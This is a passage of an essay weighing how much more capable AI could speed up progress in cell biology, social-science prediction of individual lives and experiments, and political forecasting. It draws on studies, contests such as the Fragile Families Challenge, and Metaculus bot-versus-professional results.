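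In August 2025 Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple rules. Five of the seven were foundation models, large networks that had already learned from data on great numbers of cells. One simple rule for predicting the effect of altering two genes is to add up their separate effects:

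change from altering A and B = change from altering A + change from altering B

None of the models did better than the simple rules. This is a poor result, because one of those rules just adds up the effects of disabling each gene alone, which leaves out every interaction between genes. For example, if either of two genes can do a job that the cell needs, disabling one has little effect but disabling both kills the cell. The rule wrongly predicts that the cell will be fine.

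*Systema*, a study of ten datasets, tried an even cruder rule for single genes, which predicts that altering any gene will have the average effect of altering the others. Three well-known models did about as well as the simple averages. Cells respond to many kinds of damage in similar ways, so a model can score well by learning the shared response without learning anything specific to the altered gene. In *VCBench*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on unfamiliar cells, genes and drugs. The complex models didn't consistently beat simple linear ones at predicting broad trends, and effects specific to one alteration remained hard to predict.

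Not every comparison favours the simple rules. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) presents a neural network that outperformed several of them. Rankings also change with the measure of success, and a recent review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out". But as late as November 2026, *How Far Can Linear Go?* described a linear method that had beaten three leading deep models on cell types they hadn't been trained on.

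Another paper from that month suggests that a better modeller could get more from the existing data. *The Delta Gap* (2026) describes a way to predict the effect of a new alteration from the measured effects of similar ones. The correlation between the predicted and true changes was 0.211 when a leading model chose the similar alterations, and 0.592 when the researchers chose them using the true answers. Squaring these correlations shows that the predictions can account for about 4% and 35% of the variation, respectively.

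An AI that could make those choices without seeing the answers would do far better than present models, without any new experiments. Nobody knows whether that is possible, because some of the many past experiments will match the answer by luck, and nothing known beforehand would identify them.

### Which fields have the data

In his lecture Hassabis listed what makes a problem suitable for AI: an enormous number of possible solutions, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. Protein folding met all three conditions. A given sequence usually folds into the same shape in every laboratory, so each measurement in the archive is a dependable example.

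Researchers who model cells disagree about the measure of success and have much less suitable data. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research centre in California, held the Virtual Cell Challenge, a contest to predict how cells respond when genes are altered, which *PRiMeFlow* (2026) describes. The organisers supplied data on 150 altered genes in one type of human cell. Contestants could add other data, but people have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, or about 200 million pairs of genes, and each pair may have different effects in different types of cell. More than 1,200 teams took part, so the difficulty isn't a lack of interest. According to *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), predicting responses is harder in types of cell for which contestants have seen no altered cells.

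The measurements also leave out most of what happens in a cell. Measuring a cell's RNA usually destroys the cell, so biologists can't compare the same cell before and after altering it. McCarty adds that current methods detect only a small fraction of a cell's molecules at once, and mostly produce snapshots that miss brief changes. In one experiment, biologists deleted an important gene, Akt1, from mice. About 40% died soon after birth, while the rest survived and looked normal. A forecaster who knows only that the gene is missing can only give each mouse about a 60% chance of surviving. Even a superintelligence would need to know what else differed between the mice to make a better prediction.

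In a report on "natural law models", IFP compares the data in several fields. These models are AI systems, like AlphaFold, that learn from measurements or simulations how some part of nature behaves.

| Field | What models can learn from now | What holds the field back |
|---|---|---|
| Protein shapes | Measured structures and genetic sequences | Floppy regions and unfamiliar proteins |
| DNA | Genomes from all kinds of living things | Too few genomes linked to the traits they produce |
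| New inorganic materials | Properties calculated with density functional theory | Making a new material can take years |
| Drug discovery | Protein structures and some test results | Too few well-organised results on binding and toxicity |
| Cell biology | Mostly snapshots of cells | Tools that follow many molecules over time are still in development |
| Brain circuits | Partial maps and recordings | Tools for mapping and recording many neurons are still in development |

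An AI could put scattered drug test results into a common format by itself, and could direct robots to run more standard tests. Cell biology would be harder to help with, because somebody first has to invent better instruments, and more computing power wouldn't replace them. Computing is often cheap by comparison. IFP estimates that the final training run for Evo 2 would have cost about $10 million, while the Protein Data Bank represents decades of laboratory work around the world.

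### Amodei's estimate for biology

Amodei expects AI to be especially valuable for inventing instruments and methods. He says a small number of discoveries arguably drive more than half of the progress in biology. These are usually new ways to measure living things or intervene in them precisely, such as CRISPR, genome sequencing, better microscopes and mRNA vaccines. He estimates that biologists make about one such discovery a year. He thinks powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

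The AI he has in mind is a "virtual biologist" that plans experiments, directs robots or people to carry them out, and invents new methods, as well as analysing the data people give it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that a system of 950 AI agents had made its first discovery in molecular biology. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports that some people object to presenting AI as the discoverer, because new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing collection of tools. One discovery also can't show how often such systems will make discoveries.

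Amodei's tenfold figure depends on his assumption that nearly everything else in biology follows from these discoveries. If they drove exactly half of all progress and the other half kept its present pace, making them ten times as often would speed up biology only 5.5 times.

He gives three reasons to think that intelligence is what limits these discoveries. One is that a tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. For example, Karl Deisseroth's laboratory at Stanford helped to develop both optogenetics, which makes neurons fire in response to light, and CLARITY, which makes brain tissue transparent. But this pattern is weak evidence about intelligence, because successful laboratories also attract more money, staff and equipment. A laboratory that can run ten times as many experiments as another might make ten times as many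 discoveries even if its scientists are no cleverer.

His next reason is that people could often have made discoveries years earlier. He says that biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. But in 1987 researchers had only noticed strange repeated sequences in bacterial DNA, and didn't know what they were for. In 2005 biologists reported that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which they could see only because others had sequenced those viruses by then. Experiments in 2007 confirmed that the system protects bacteria, and in 2012 researchers showed how to aim one of its enzymes at a chosen piece of DNA. A superintelligence might have saved most of the seven years after 2005, but less of the 18 years before, when much of the evidence didn't exist.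 Even so, this is his best argument, because an AI that has read everything might find other useful facts that biologists have recorded and overlooked.

Amodei's remaining reason is that many successful projects started with little money or as afterthoughts, which suggests that ingenuity matters more than resources. But people remember the cheap projects that worked, and if thousands of others failed, the successes may have been partly luck. Some of Amodei's examples also required enormous resources. The US government planned 15 years of work to sequence the first human genome, and AlphaFold, which he calls a proof of principle, learned from decades of publicly funded measurements.

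He adds that most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could pursue them at once. He doubts that AI could produce 100 years of progress in one year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and because experiments take time and rarely work on the first attempt.

### How much time experiments take

According to McCarty, copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells can take up to a week, and nearly every experiment in molecular biology requires it. Human cells divide about once a day, and Alzheimer's disease develops over decades.

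Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, of which the researchers spend 80 waiting for experiments and 20 thinking. Even if an AI did the thinking instantly, the project would still take 80 weeks, so it would go only 1.25 times as fast. To finish ten times as fast, the AI would also have to cut the waiting to 10 weeks. If the experiments have to run one after another and each takes equally long, it could run only an eighth as many.

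Better thinking can sometimes reduce the waiting by much more than that. Suppose that one of 1,000 genes makes cells resistant to a drug, and that each test takes a week. Testing the genes one at a time would take about 500 weeks on average. A cleverer researcher could do it in one week:

1. Give each gene a number and write it in binary, which takes ten digits.
2. Prepare ten batches of cells, one for each digit. To each batch, add all the genes that have a 1 in that position, with only one gene in each cell.
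3. Treat all ten batches with the drug at the same time.
4. Write 1 for each batch in which some cells survive and 0 for each of the others. The result is the number of the gene.

This assumes that the tests are reliable and that exactly one gene works. A superintelligence with no prior reason to suspect particular genes couldn't guarantee an answer with fewer than ten yes-or-no tests, because nine can distinguish only 512 possibilities. Biologists already combine experiments in similar ways, including in Perturb-seq, so an AI would have to find shortcuts they have missed. It might use published results to rule out most of the genes, or design a test that gives more than a yes-or-no answer.

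A superintelligent AI could also make experiments faster. McCarty suggests replacing the usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, which divides about every 20 minutes, with one from a salt marsh that divides every 9.4 minutes. But experiments can fail for reasons that nobody has recorded. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. An AI would have needed a person or a very observant robot to notice the oily film the chemical left.

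Trials of new drugs on people are slower still. Amodei argues that much of the delay comes from having to measure carefully the benefits of drugs that barely work. The number of patients needed shrinks with the square of the effect, so a drug with five times the effect needs about a twenty-fifth as many. Regulators can also approve better drugs faster, as they did with the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which took nine months. A treatment for ageing would still take decades to test unless biologists had an early measurement that reliably predicts how long a person will live.

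### Does intelligence run out of things to improve?

The economist Ioana Marinescu and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording apply a similar idea to the whole economy. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings Institution paper, divide production into physical capacity, P, and intelligence, I. A laboratory's physical capacity would include its microscopes and the people who handle its samples. Total output is

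Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here τ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight given to physical capacity, and ρ measures how easily intelligence can replace it. If ρ is negative, the two are complements, so each is of limited use without the other. Y then approaches a limit of τ^(1/ρ) × P as I grows.

The 100-week project is a special case. If τ is 0.8, ρ is −1 and P is 1, the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.8 + 0.2/I). Output is 1 when I is 1 and can never exceed 1.25. If ρ is ½ instead, a hundredfold increase in intelligence multiplies output by 7.8, and further increases raise it without limit.

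The conclusion that intelligence saturates therefore depends on assuming that ρ is negative. Kording and Marinescu base their value of ρ on studies of how workers and machines combine in manufacturing, which may be a poor guide to biology. They also cite evidence that the productivity of research has fallen by 8 to 10% a year while the number of researchers has grown. At that rate, research effort has to double about every seven or eight years to keep progress steady. The decline fits their view, but it would also happen if the easiest discoveries came first and the rest required cleverer researchers, not just more of them.

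The ceiling also depends on P, so an AI that doubled the number of working laboratories would double the ceiling. An AI could also replace some physical work with thinking, and Kording and Marinescu accept that technology could make intelligence a better substitute for physical work. Their formula is therefore most convincing over a year or two, when the number of laboratories can't change much. Amodei's estimate covers five to ten years, which leaves time to build laboratories and invent methods.

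### More hypotheses than scientists can test

Scientists who use today's AI already report that experiments are slowing their research. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they spent on more research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, a larger share than said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as doing experiments and collecting data.

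This is what one would expect if ideas became easier to generate but experiments did not become easier to run. However, a longer backlog doesn't mean that scientists have more good ideas, since AI may also suggest many that aren't worth testing. Hall reports that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking the AI's work. The survey covered many sciences, and it may include too many frequent users of AI because it recruited people through online panels.

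Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions with the company's AI models and found that scientists hardly used them for physical tasks. In its scenarios, present AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and automating every step that isn't physical could multiply it by up to 16. The gains were smaller in biology and chemistry because laboratory work limited them. These scenarios rest on assumptions about how the steps of research fit together, so they aren't forecasts.

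None of these studies tests the virtual biologist Amodei describes. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. An AI that ran its own experiments might shorten the backlog instead of adding to it, but it would need laboratories it could operate. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who has built automated virtual laboratories, told Hall that automation in real laboratories is so far mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder.

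## Predicting individual lives and the results of social experiments

Social scientists already have decades of records about millions of people, while biologists often have to wait for experiments. The commenter who expected in 2013 that an AI's advantage would be larger in social science thought that people were bad at making sense of such records. There is a good case for this view. According to *What failure to predict life outcomes can teach us* (Garip, 2020), social scientists usually pick a few inputs, assume they have a simple relationship to an outcome, and estimate its strength. But a child's school results may depend on hundreds of things that change one another's effects. For example, a parent's job loss may matter much more in a family without savings. An AI could consider all of these things together, and wouldn't have to keep its model simple enough to explain.

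The case against is that the records may not contain the answer, in which case no amount of skill will find it there.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2017 contest that tested this. The contest used data from a study of families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the parents at the birth and again when the child was 1, 3, 5 and 9. They had also visited homes, tested the children and questioned their teachers. Social scientists had published more than 750 articles using the data.

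Contestants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, along with what had happened to half the families by the time the child was 15. They had to predict six outcomes for the other half: the child's grades, the child's "grit" (perseverance), whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it had suffered, whether the main carer had been laid off, and whether the carer had taken part in job training. Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning.

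Nobody predicted any of the outcomes well. The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. Explaining 20% of the variation makes the typical error only about 11% smaller than guessing the average for everybody. The organisers compared the entries with a simple regression that used the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, plus the outcome itself (or something close to it) at age 9. With these four variables, the regression did nearly as well as the best entries and better than many of the others.

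The teams used very different methods, but their predictions resembled one another much more than they resembled the actual outcomes. They also tended to fail on the same families. This is not very surprising, because a model that predicts something near the average for everyone will be wrong about a child with exceptionally good or bad grades. Still, if the methods had been the main problem, some of the 160 teams would probably have done much better than the rest. Sara McLanahan, a sociologist who helped to organise the contest, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing some important variables.

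### Errors that a better modeller could not remove

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, separate the two possibilities mathematically. Consider all the children whose recorded answers are identical. Their grades will still differ, and the best possible prediction for any of them is the group's average. The expected squared error of a forecast is then

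error = spread of outcomes within the group + (prediction − group average)²

averaged over all such groups. The first term is the irreducible error. The second is the learning error, which a better modeller can reduce.

Suppose half of the children in a group have a grade average of 2.5 and half have 3.5. A modeller who predicts 2.8 for all of them has an expected squared error of 0.29. A superintelligence that predicted 3.0 would reduce this to 0.25, the lowest error possible without new information.

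Nobody can measure the first term directly in the Fragile Families data, because no two children are likely to share all 12,942 answers. Even yes-or-no questions would allow far more combinations of answers than there have ever been people. Lundberg and colleagues therefore interviewed 40 families, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse than the contest's best model predicted.

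Contestants could use survey data only up to age 9, and some of the children's lives changed after that. Bella had a happy childhood, but then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles attended an online school and usually did well. During the term being predicted, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games instead, and his grade average was 1.75 rather than the 3.15 the model had predicted.

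In other cases the survey had missed something. Hennessey said at age 9 that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but the survey didn't record that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning when her mother couldn't. An AI could have predicted these children's grades better only if somebody had asked better questions.

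These stories don't show how much of the error was irreducible. A family that looks back on a bad year can usually find a cause for it, and other children may have been through something similar without their grades falling. Lundberg and colleagues also think the learning error was probably large. If an expert narrowed the variables down to 1,000 and allowed each pair to interact, a model would have 500,500 quantities to estimate from 2,121 children. A superintelligence might do better by using knowledge from other sources about which of these quantities matter, though Lundberg and colleagues saw no sign that any human expert has such knowledge.

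### More outcomes, more people and newer models

Later researchers have looked for outcomes that are easier to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used data on the same families to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. For the median outcome, the best model explained 3% of the variation, only one percentage point more than a regression on a single variable. The children's height was among the most predictable outcomes, at 62%, but a model given only a child's sex and relative height at age 9 did just as well. Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and data from half of the families, and say newer kinds of model might do better.

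If the problem were too few families, records from a whole country should help. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch adults would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some trained their models on survey data from 987 people. Others used government registers covering about four million people, with details of their work, income, housing and relatives. The contest scored entries by F1, which is 1 when a model identifies everyone who had a child and nobody else.

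The best survey model scored 0.76 and the best register model 0.59. Part of this gap arose because births were more common in the survey, but the survey model still scored 0.63 after the organisers adjusted for that. Unlike the registers, the survey recorded whether people said they intended to have a child. A model that used only those stated intentions scored 0.64 on the original survey data, more than most of the entries. With the registers, a language model and another network trained on sequences of life events each scored 0.57, slightly less than a conventional method. Training the winning register model on more than about 100,000 people hardly improved it.

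Sivak and colleagues could also estimate the best possible score, because doctors know roughly how much luck affects whether people conceive a child and carry it to term. They simulated people whose intentions were known and never changed, so that only biological chance and failed contraception could cause errors. The best possible score for the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births resulted from failed contraception. That leaves some room to improve on 0.76, but an AI might not be able to get that far with the same data, because real people change their minds or separate from their partners, and a survey from 2020 can't record a separation in 2022.

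Richer data may reduce some of these errors. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models could predict the cognitive ability and education of British people born in 1958 from essays they had written, about as well as or better than genetic data or expert assessments could. An essay can contain the kind of detail that Hennessey's multiple-choice answer left out. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) write each event in a person's life as a sentence so that a language model can use its general knowledge to interpret it. This might reduce the learning error when a study has only a few thousand people.

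A more capable general model isn't automatically much better at predicting how individuals behave. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small language model, Chiron, on questionnaires, personal writing and experiments. They then gave it some information about a person and asked how that person had answered other questions. Its accuracy averaged 50% across 29 kinds of behaviour, compared with 39% to 42% for much more capable general models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Specialised training reduced the learning error, so the general models had not reached the highest accuracy possible. But many of the questions came from the same questionnaire as the information Chiron received, which makes the answers much easier to predict than a child's grades six years ahead.

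### Predicting the results of experiments

Language models have done better at predicting how an experiment will affect people on average. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with 476 measured effects. In a typical experiment, some people read a persuasive message, others don't, and researchers compare their opinions afterwards. Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer as various Americans would, with and without the message, and took the difference between the answers as its prediction. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the true effects, and GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters.

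A high correlation shows that GPT-4 was good at ranking the effects, but not that it got their sizes right. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. GPT-4 made a similar error. Steve Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology, notes that its predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. The version of the study later published in *Nature* also covered a second set of 606 effects from very large studies, where the correlations were lower but still similar to those of pooled expert forecasts. Bickley adds that combining the model's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone, so each must have contained information the other lacked.

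Other researchers have tried harder cases. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tested a system on 276 experiments that economists had run outside the laboratory. It was right 78% of the time, but did worse on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, simulated groups of people discussing foreign policy. The simulated effects pointed the same way as the human ones in five of six comparisons, but random guessing would do at least that well about 11% of the time. One of the experiments was also a version of a famous psychological problem, in which people take more risks when the options are described in terms of deaths rather than lives saved, so the result was probably in the model's training data.

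*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes a more basic objection to such simulations. A model that has learned which opinions older people tend to hold may produce realistic survey answers but still fail to predict how a message would change those opinions. Researchers therefore have to check the predicted effects themselves against experiments with real people.

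Simulated people can also be too much alike. Researchers often express an effect as

d = (average with the message − average without it) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If a message shifts the average by 2 points and people's answers vary by 10, d is 0.2. A model that predicts the shift perfectly but gives its simulated people a spread of only 1 point gets a d of 2. Ye and colleagues found that general models' estimates of d were wrong by between 1.3 and 3.9 on average. Chiron's average error was 0.22, because they had trained it on simulated groups whose answers varied as much as real people's. It also got the direction right for about 90% of effects in studies it hadn't seen. But psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, so an error of 0.22 can be larger than the effect itself.

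Such errors are weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. An AI that knew its simulated people were too similar could take the spread of answers from earlier surveys, and one that knew its predictions were usually twice as large as they should be could halve them.

### Centaur and the difference between fitting and explaining

In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur in *Nature*, intending it as a general model of human choices. They further trained an existing language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, written out as text. Centaur learned to predict each person's next choice from the instructions and the person's earlier choices. For people who weren't in its training data, it predicted choices better than psychologists' specialised models in nearly every experiment. It also predicted choices well in some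 altered experiments, such as one with a new story that replaced spaceships with magic carpets.

Predicting the next choice in a game is much easier than predicting someone's life, because the outcome comes seconds later instead of years later and the experimenter controls almost everything in between. Lundberg and colleagues list very short forecasts among the cases where they would expect better predictions.

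Critics objected that Centaur fits behaviour without explaining it. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and others pointed out that Centaur could recall far longer lists of digits than people can, so the way it produces answers can't be much like human memory. Ye and colleagues warn that models trained directly on behaviour can learn shortcuts that work only for a particular task. The model that predicted planets' orbits without learning Newton's law had the same weakness.

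Such a model can still help people find an explanation. If it predicts a choice correctly and a psychological theory doesn't, the choice follows some pattern that the theory doesn't capture. Binz and colleagues used Centaur this way to improve a simple model of how people choose between products. When neither predicts the choice, researchers can't tell whether there is a pattern to find.

### Why averages are easier than single lives

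Much of what makes one person's life unpredictable, such as a father's death or meeting a mentor, cancels out in an average over many people. Suppose the grades of children with similar records typically differ from their average by 0.6 of a point. Even the best prediction for one child will then usually be wrong by about that much. But if the differences are independent, the average grade of n children typically varies by only 0.6/√n, which is 0.02 of a point for 900 children.

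Cantrell and colleagues found a small effect of this kind even within single families. For outcomes that combined several answers, such as a scale of material hardship, their models explained a median of 6% of the variation, compared with 2% for other outcomes.

Averaging doesn't remove the effect of an event that affects everyone. If a recession lowers all 900 children's grades by 0.1, it lowers their average by 0.1 too. Experiments largely avoid this problem because researchers assign people to two groups at random and the recession affects both, so its effect mostly cancels when they subtract one group's average from the other's. The effect of a tutoring scheme may therefore be easier to predict than next year's average grade.

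An average can also be stable without being easy to predict. Averaging removes most of the irreducible error but leaves the learning error, since a modeller may be wrong about how a typical person responds. A more intelligent modeller can reduce this sort of error. Garip makes a related point in defence of social science, arguing that researchers who can't forecast each person's future can still describe groups and find out what causes what.

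### Finding causes and designing studies

Intelligence would probably help social scientists more with finding causes than with predicting individual lives. However, more records of the same kind may not be enough to identify a cause. Suppose pupils with tutors have an average grade of 2.6 and other pupils average 2.9. Tutoring may lower grades by 0.3, or it may raise them by 0.2 if the pupils with tutors would have averaged 2.4 without them. Both explanations predict the same grades, so records of a million more pupils wouldn't show which is right.

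To measure the effect of tutoring, a clever researcher looks for a situation in which similar pupils were treated differently. For example, a school with too few tutors may have held a lottery, or given tutors only to pupils who scored below 60 on a test, which lets the researcher compare pupils who scored 59 with those who scored 60. An AI that had read every school's records and rules might find thousands of such cases that nobody had thought to use. This is the kind of advantage the 2013 commenter had in mind, and it requires no new data. But for some questions no such case may exist, and the AI would then have to persuade someone to run an experiment.

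Finding causes may also be more useful than making better predictions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes theoretical work in which, when resources were very scarce, providing more help usually achieved more than slightly improving the choice of who received it.

An AI could also choose better questions. In the Dutch contest, asking about a thousand people whether they wanted a child helped prediction more than registers covering millions did. An AI that understood why the existing data failed could work out which question to add next, as researchers did on a small scale through the interviews with Hennessey and Lola.

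A superintelligent AI could also help choose which experiments to run. A message with ten parts and three versions of each part has 59,049 possible forms, far more than anyone can test on people. Zhu and colleagues recommend using simulations to choose which treatments to test. For this, a model needs to rank the treatments roughly correctly, but predicting effects twice as large as they really are does little harm.

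Researchers would then need real participants for the experiment itself. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) studies ways to combine people's answers with a model's predictions instead of replacing the people. In one simple version, the model predicts each participant's answer from what is known beforehand, and the researchers analyse only the differences between the real answers and suitably scaled predictions. If the predictions have a correlation of r with the answers, the experiment needs about 1 − r² times as many people for the same precision. An experiment that would otherwise need 1,000 participants would need about 190 with a correlation of 0.9, and about 840 with a correlation of 0.4.

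## Forecasting political and economic events

An election happens only once, so its forecasters can't rely on errors cancelling out as they do in the average result of an experiment. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting political and economic predictions from experts. Harford (2026) recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the experts did barely better than chance. Tetlock later found a small group who did much better, the superforecasters whose tournament scores Sotala cited.

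AI systems have now roughly caught up with such people. In September 2026, one won the Metaculus Cup, a contest that the forecasting website Metaculus holds every season. No AI had won it before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports that in early July, forecasters on the site had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning.

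Luck matters in a contest with only about fifty questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) shows the leading bot 40 points ahead of the best human on 20 August. A forecaster can lose that much on one question by assigning a probability of 50% instead of 75% to an event that then happens. Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions without seeing each other's forecasts.

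### How Metaculus keeps score

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that all the site's scores start from the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. When two teams compete, the bots' score on a question is

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the bots gave an event a 70% chance, the professionals gave it 80%, and it happened, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or about −13.

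Forecasters do best under this rule by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely but reports 90% loses about 4.4 points on average. The penalty for overconfidence is severe. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.9 points if the event happens and loses 230 if it doesn't.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score for each season. The last column below converts each score into the probability the professionals would typically have given the true outcome when the bots gave it 50%.

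| Season | Bots' average score | Professionals' probability |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 56% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 60% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 61% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 50.6% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 50.1% |

If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points 93.5% of the time. That implies a margin of error of about six points, so the professionals could be six points better than the bots or six points worse. After a similar result in spring, Metaculus warned that it "should not be confused with a tie", because there were too few questions to show that the teams were equal. Reducing the margin to two points would take about ten times as many questions. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot in summer, compared with nine in spring.

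Results on ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, are similar. In 2025 superforecasters were still ahead of AI. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, noted that the forecaster Nate Silver had guessed AI would catch up in 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen in one or two. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters.

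This comparison is weaker than the one at Metaculus, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones now. The institute adjusts for difficulty, but says the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, adds in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters mostly worked alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams and update regularly. The company has a commercial reason to object, but research supports its claim that teams of forecasters beat individuals.

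### What a tie shows

Superforecasters score 68.9 on ForecastBench and the best AI scores 68.8, on a scale where constant 50–50 guesses get 50 and being certain and right every time gets 100. They may be level because both are near the limit of what can be predicted, or because AI is passing through the human level on its way up. The scores don't show which. Harford correctly describes 68.9 as a lot worse than omniscience, but not all of the gap to 100 can be closed. Someone who gives 89% to every forecast and is right 89% of the time also scores about 69, and if nobody could have known more about those events, that is the best score anyone could expect.

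The tie could also arise because the forecasters see the same market prices. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Forecasters are shown that price, and Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of one AI model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the price. The two that came close were an AI system from the company Cassi and the superforecasters. The price may already reflect all the evidence anybody has, but forecasters who stay close to it would get similar scores even if it didn't.

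Some evidence suggests that market prices could be more accurate. Alexander met the founder of an AI forecasting company who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. But founders whose systems lost money are less likely to tell such stories, and some traders get lucky. The founder also said he couldn't repeat this, because his AI had already made the easy profits and was now competing with similar systems. Prices can therefore move closer to the ceiling on accuracy as more AI systems trade.

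Waiting for more results is the most direct way to tell the explanations apart. People can't have been at the ceiling if the bots build a clear lead over several seasons, but they probably were near it if better models keep arriving for years and never get ahead. Alexander expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. The next Cup ends on 1 January 2027, and the Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecasts in the autumn of 2026.

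Metaculus could learn something sooner by averaging the two teams' forecasts. If either team already gave the best probabilities the available evidence allows, averaging its forecasts with the other's couldn't improve its expected score. An average that clearly beat both teams would therefore show that both had room to improve. They might still have room to improve if it didn't, since they might make the same mistakes. In spring the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. The difference is small enough to be luck, but it suggests that the best single bot still fell short of the best probabilities the evidence allowed.

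### Reasons to expect a small advantage

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially those working in teams with simple software. They think such questions have high irreducible error, the error no modeller can remove with the available data, and that people are already close to the limit. Alexander usually disagrees with them, but says he has never found a decisive refutation of this prediction.

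The 2026 results fit the prediction so far, since the bots are level with a team of professionals but haven't clearly beaten them. But the results don't yet support the reason behind the prediction, because an AI about to overtake people would also have been level with them at some point. The bots' score rose by nearly 19 points between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026, then by only one more point by summer. The margins of error are too wide to conclude that progress has stopped.

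The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman expect a superintelligence's advantage to shrink the further ahead it forecasts. They argue that ability matters most over short periods, when detailed prediction is possible, and that over long periods everyone has to rely on rules of thumb. AI Impacts summarises their evidence from Sweden, where doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, whose work involves longer-term goals. On this view, a chief executive with AI advisers might do as well as an AI running the company alone.

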